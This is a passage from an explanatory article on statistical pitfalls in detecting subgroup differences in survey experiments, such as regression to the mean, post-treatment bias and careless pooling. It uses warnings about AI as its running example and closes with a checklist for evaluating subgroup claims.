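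A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can also provide evidence of no difference. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' second experiment, the results were about 73 times more likely without a backfire effect than with one, where a backfire effect means that corrections raise belief more than the control condition does. The figure depends on the size of the backfire effect assumed under the alternative hypothesis, so readers need to see that assumption too.

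### Why extreme answers drift back

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea of regression to the mean back to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves and short parents tend to have children taller than themselves. Extreme survey answers move back towards the average in the same way.

If worry averages 3.0 on a five-point scale and two answers from the same person correlate at 0.7, people whose first answers average 1.5 will average about 1.95 the second time, and people who start at 4.5 will average 4.05, even with no new information. If a warning then raises everyone's worry by 0.2 points, the second averages will be 2.15 and 4.25.

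| First answer | Change without the warning | Change with the warning | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned, averaging 1.5 | +0.45 | +0.65 | +0.2 |
| Already worried, averaging 4.5 | −0.45 | −0.25 | +0.2 |

A before-and-after study would record only the third column. It would seem to show that the warning persuaded the unconcerned and backfired among the worried, when in fact it affected both groups equally. A control group reveals this as long as the researchers sort its members by their first answers in the same way. (A ceiling can still squeeze the effect at the top of the scale.)

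Swire-Thompson and colleagues' first experiment gives an idea of how much answers change on their own. Among people who read corrections of false claims, an average of 12.7% rated a given claim at least two points higher on an 11-point scale three weeks later. But 24% of people who read no corrections also raised their ratings by that much, so the increases among those who read corrections do not by themselves show that the corrections backfired. The researchers recruited the two groups in separate phases instead of assigning people at random, but the second experiment, which used random assignment, supported the same conclusion.

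Noisy first answers also put some people in the wrong group, which is a problem even in a proper experiment. If a fifth of the people classed as unconcerned are really worried, and a fifth of those classed as worried are really unconcerned, a true difference of 0.20 between the effects on the two groups shrinks to 0.12, and detecting it takes almost three times as many people. Asking several questions about prior worry, preferably on more than one day, would sort people more accurately than asking one.

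### When to ask about the moderator

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that measuring a moderator after the treatment can make a helpful treatment look harmful. In their example, a civics course makes many students more interested in politics, and a researcher then compares voting only among students who report low interest afterwards. In this group, the students who took the course are those it failed to interest, while the others include many whom it would have interested. The course may therefore appear to reduce voting, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

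Dropping people for something the treatment could affect, such as rushing through an article, causes the same problem. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 and found some version of this mistake in 35 of them.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* describes a safer procedure. The researchers measured age, party, digital literacy, social media use and attentiveness before anyone saw a labelled post, so they could study attentive people separately without the label affecting who counted as attentive.

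Asking first is also risky because the question may change how people respond to the message. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines an experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley on whether voters who feel insecure about their land respond more to a politician who talks about land rights. Horowitz and Klaus, who ran the experiment, randomly assigned voters to be asked about their land before or after the speech. In the ethnic group where they expected the pattern, the speech had an effect 25 to 50 percentage points larger on insecure voters, whether the question came before or after. But each half had fewer than 190 people, and the result was statistically significant only when the researchers combined them.

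Blackwell and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, neither order reveals even the direction of an interaction. In the worst case, asking about land might have reversed everybody's answer. The proof has to allow for such extreme cases, even if they are unlikely in ordinary surveys. Two recent studies that varied when researchers asked about moderators found similar interactions either way, though neither tested warnings about AI. Post-treatment bias seems the greater danger for questions such as "how worried are you about AI?", because a warning is meant to change the answers. The order probably matters much less for questions about party or education.

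### What a party difference may stand for

People aren't randomly assigned to parties, so a difference in how Republicans and Democrats respond may reflect education. Suppose a warning raises concern by 0.3 points among graduates and 0.1 among everyone else, whatever their party. If 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are graduates, as in Bloom and Makridis's sample of workers, the average effect will be 0.21 points among Democrats and 0.16 among Republicans.

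To separate the influence of party from that of education, researchers have to let the message's effect vary with both. Adding education to the regression only as a control variable accounts for its link with worry, but not for its influence on how people respond to the message.

A simpler mistake is also possible, which is to read one subgroup's effect in a regression table as the average effect. If a table codes Democrats as 0 and Republicans as 1, and includes an interaction between party and the warning, the coefficient for "warning" is the effect among Democrats. One reader of Gelman's post describes a health study that made this mistake. Good leadership appeared to help small hospitals learn from safety incidents but to make no difference in large ones, yet the study concluded that leadership was important in general and more so in small hospitals.

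### Better ways to look for differences

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* preregistered five moderators, including perceived AI risk and left-right ideology, and predicted a direction for the ones it describes in detail. The results could therefore contradict these predictions, and they only weakly supported the one about ideology.

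The same study compares people who scored 1 to 3 on perceived risk with those who scored 5 to 7. This makes the chart easy to read, but it leaves out everyone who answered 4 and treats a 5 the same as a 7. Using the whole scale generally gives more precise estimates if researchers allow for a curved relationship, since people in the middle may change their views the most.

Multilevel models handle small groups by estimating all the groups' effects together. They move each estimate towards the overall average, and move the least certain estimates the most. Suppose the average effect of a warning is 0.10, and the estimate for 300 dismissive people is −0.15. If effects usually differ little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the model revises −0.15 to about +0.06, and the warning no longer appears to backfire. If they usually differ a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the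 revised estimate is −0.09. The model has to estimate how much effects differ from the data on the other groups, and a study with four or five groups has too few to do this well.

Machine-learning methods can search for groups that researchers didn't specify in advance, such as young men who distrust scientists and never use chatbots. Because a search through thousands of combinations will always find some differences by chance, researchers should run the search on a random half of the data and test the results on the other half. This guards against false positives but reduces precision. With 1,500 people left for the test, the smallest detectable difference between two equally sized groups is about 0.29.

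Another check is to run the search in two separate samples. *Effect of Physician Gender and Race on Simulated Patients’ Ratings and Confidence* did this with Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that combines many small decision trees to predict the effect on each participant. The predicted effects were close to zero in both samples, and no kind of participant stood out, not even older white men with prejudiced views and no degree.

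When researchers don't know what divides people, they can test whether answers vary more in the treatment group than in the control group, as Guess and Coppock did. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* (Nestler and Salditt, 2024) found in simulations that all the tests it tried had low power in small and moderate samples. Suppose a message moves half of its readers by 0.30 standard deviations and the other half by −0.10. If answers follow a bell curve and these effects are unrelated to people's starting views, the standard deviation in the treatment group rises by only 2%, and an experiment with 3,000 people has about a 12% chance of detecting the increase. If the researchers had measured the characteristic that separates the two halves, 800 people would have been enough. Asking a careful question about prior belief can therefore help more than adding thousands of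 participants.

Pooling several experiments is the most realistic way to reach the sample sizes that interactions require, but careless pooling can create differences that were not present in any of the studies. For example, one study might test a long article on a sample that is 80% Democrats, with an effect of 0.4 in both parties, while another of the same size tests short headlines on a sample that is 20% Democrats, with an effect of 0.1 in both. Mixing the participants together would give an effect of 0.34 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, only because more of the Democrats read the article. Estimating the interaction within each study first and then averaging the results avoids this problem. According to *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis*, most of the adequately described medical studies in one review had failed to separate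 differences within studies from differences between them.

Outside data can also help a single experiment detect subgroup differences. In simulations for *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025), two methods that used 1,000 outside records raised the chance of detecting a moderator by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the outside data didn't fully match the trial. Ordinary pooling of the same data produced too many false positives.

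### How much effects vary in practice

*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) provides the broadest evidence on how much subgroup effects differ. It compares 27 survey experiments, most run on nationally representative samples of Americans, with repetitions on people paid to do online tasks. It estimates each effect separately in up to 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

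The original estimate for a group differed significantly from its repetition in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 20. No group ever moved significantly one way in the original and significantly the other way in the repetition. Across all the studies, the slopes relating the two sets of estimates for each group ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, where 1 means perfect agreement. For example, a message that worked well on Republicans in one sample generally worked well on Republicans in the other.

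Within a single study, however, the groups that responded most in the original mostly weren't the ones that responded most in the repetition. Nearly all the groups were close to the study's average effect, so their ranking was largely noise. Someone who concluded from one of these studies that the treatment worked best on, say, women over 60 would usually have been wrong about the repetition.

Coppock and colleagues conclude that effects vary little between people in experiments of this kind. They acknowledge that their subgroups were small and that larger samples would reveal more differences, but argue that any difference that takes so many people to find can't be large. Gelman, in *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), replies that all effects vary, and that researchers can often say only that their data can't show by how much. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and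 Mullinix (2018)* explains that the original analyses used 69,599 observations, not the 101,745 responses given in the article's summary, though none of the estimates changes.

Both sides can be right about AI. The study makes it unlikely that a typical message moves broad groups, such as men and women or Republicans and Democrats, by very different amounts, so surprising claims of that kind deserve more doubt. But the six characteristics did not include prior belief or familiarity with the subject, which matter most in the AI studies. The researchers also did not look at small groups with a particular view, such as the dismissive. A group that makes up a tenth of the public could react differently without visibly changing the averages for men or Republicans.

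Differences in results between studies may also come more from how the studies were done than from who took part. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, which draws on 86 earlier investigations of how research results vary, found that results varied less between populations than between study designs or methods of analysis. That may be why the experiments on AI use and AI knowledge found opposite patterns.

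### Checking a claim about a subgroup

Medical researchers judge subgroup claims with an instrument called ICEMAN. As *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes it, its questions include whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether a test of the interaction makes chance an unlikely explanation. A reader of a claim such as "warnings about AI backfire among conservatives" could ask much the same, with some additions:

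1. Did the researchers assign the message at random, and did they compare conservatives who received it with conservatives who didn't?
2. Did they ask about ideology, prior worry or AI use before the message?
3. How many people were in the smallest group? Dividing 5.6 by the square root of that number gives the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that the study could reliably detect there.
4. Does the study report the difference between the groups, with an interval, or only that one effect was significant and the other wasn't?
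5. Did the researchers predict this difference, and how many others did they test?
6. If they found no difference, how large a difference does the interval still allow?
7. Could the limits of the answer scale, or another characteristic such as age or education, explain the result?
8. Has anyone found the same difference with new participants and a different message?
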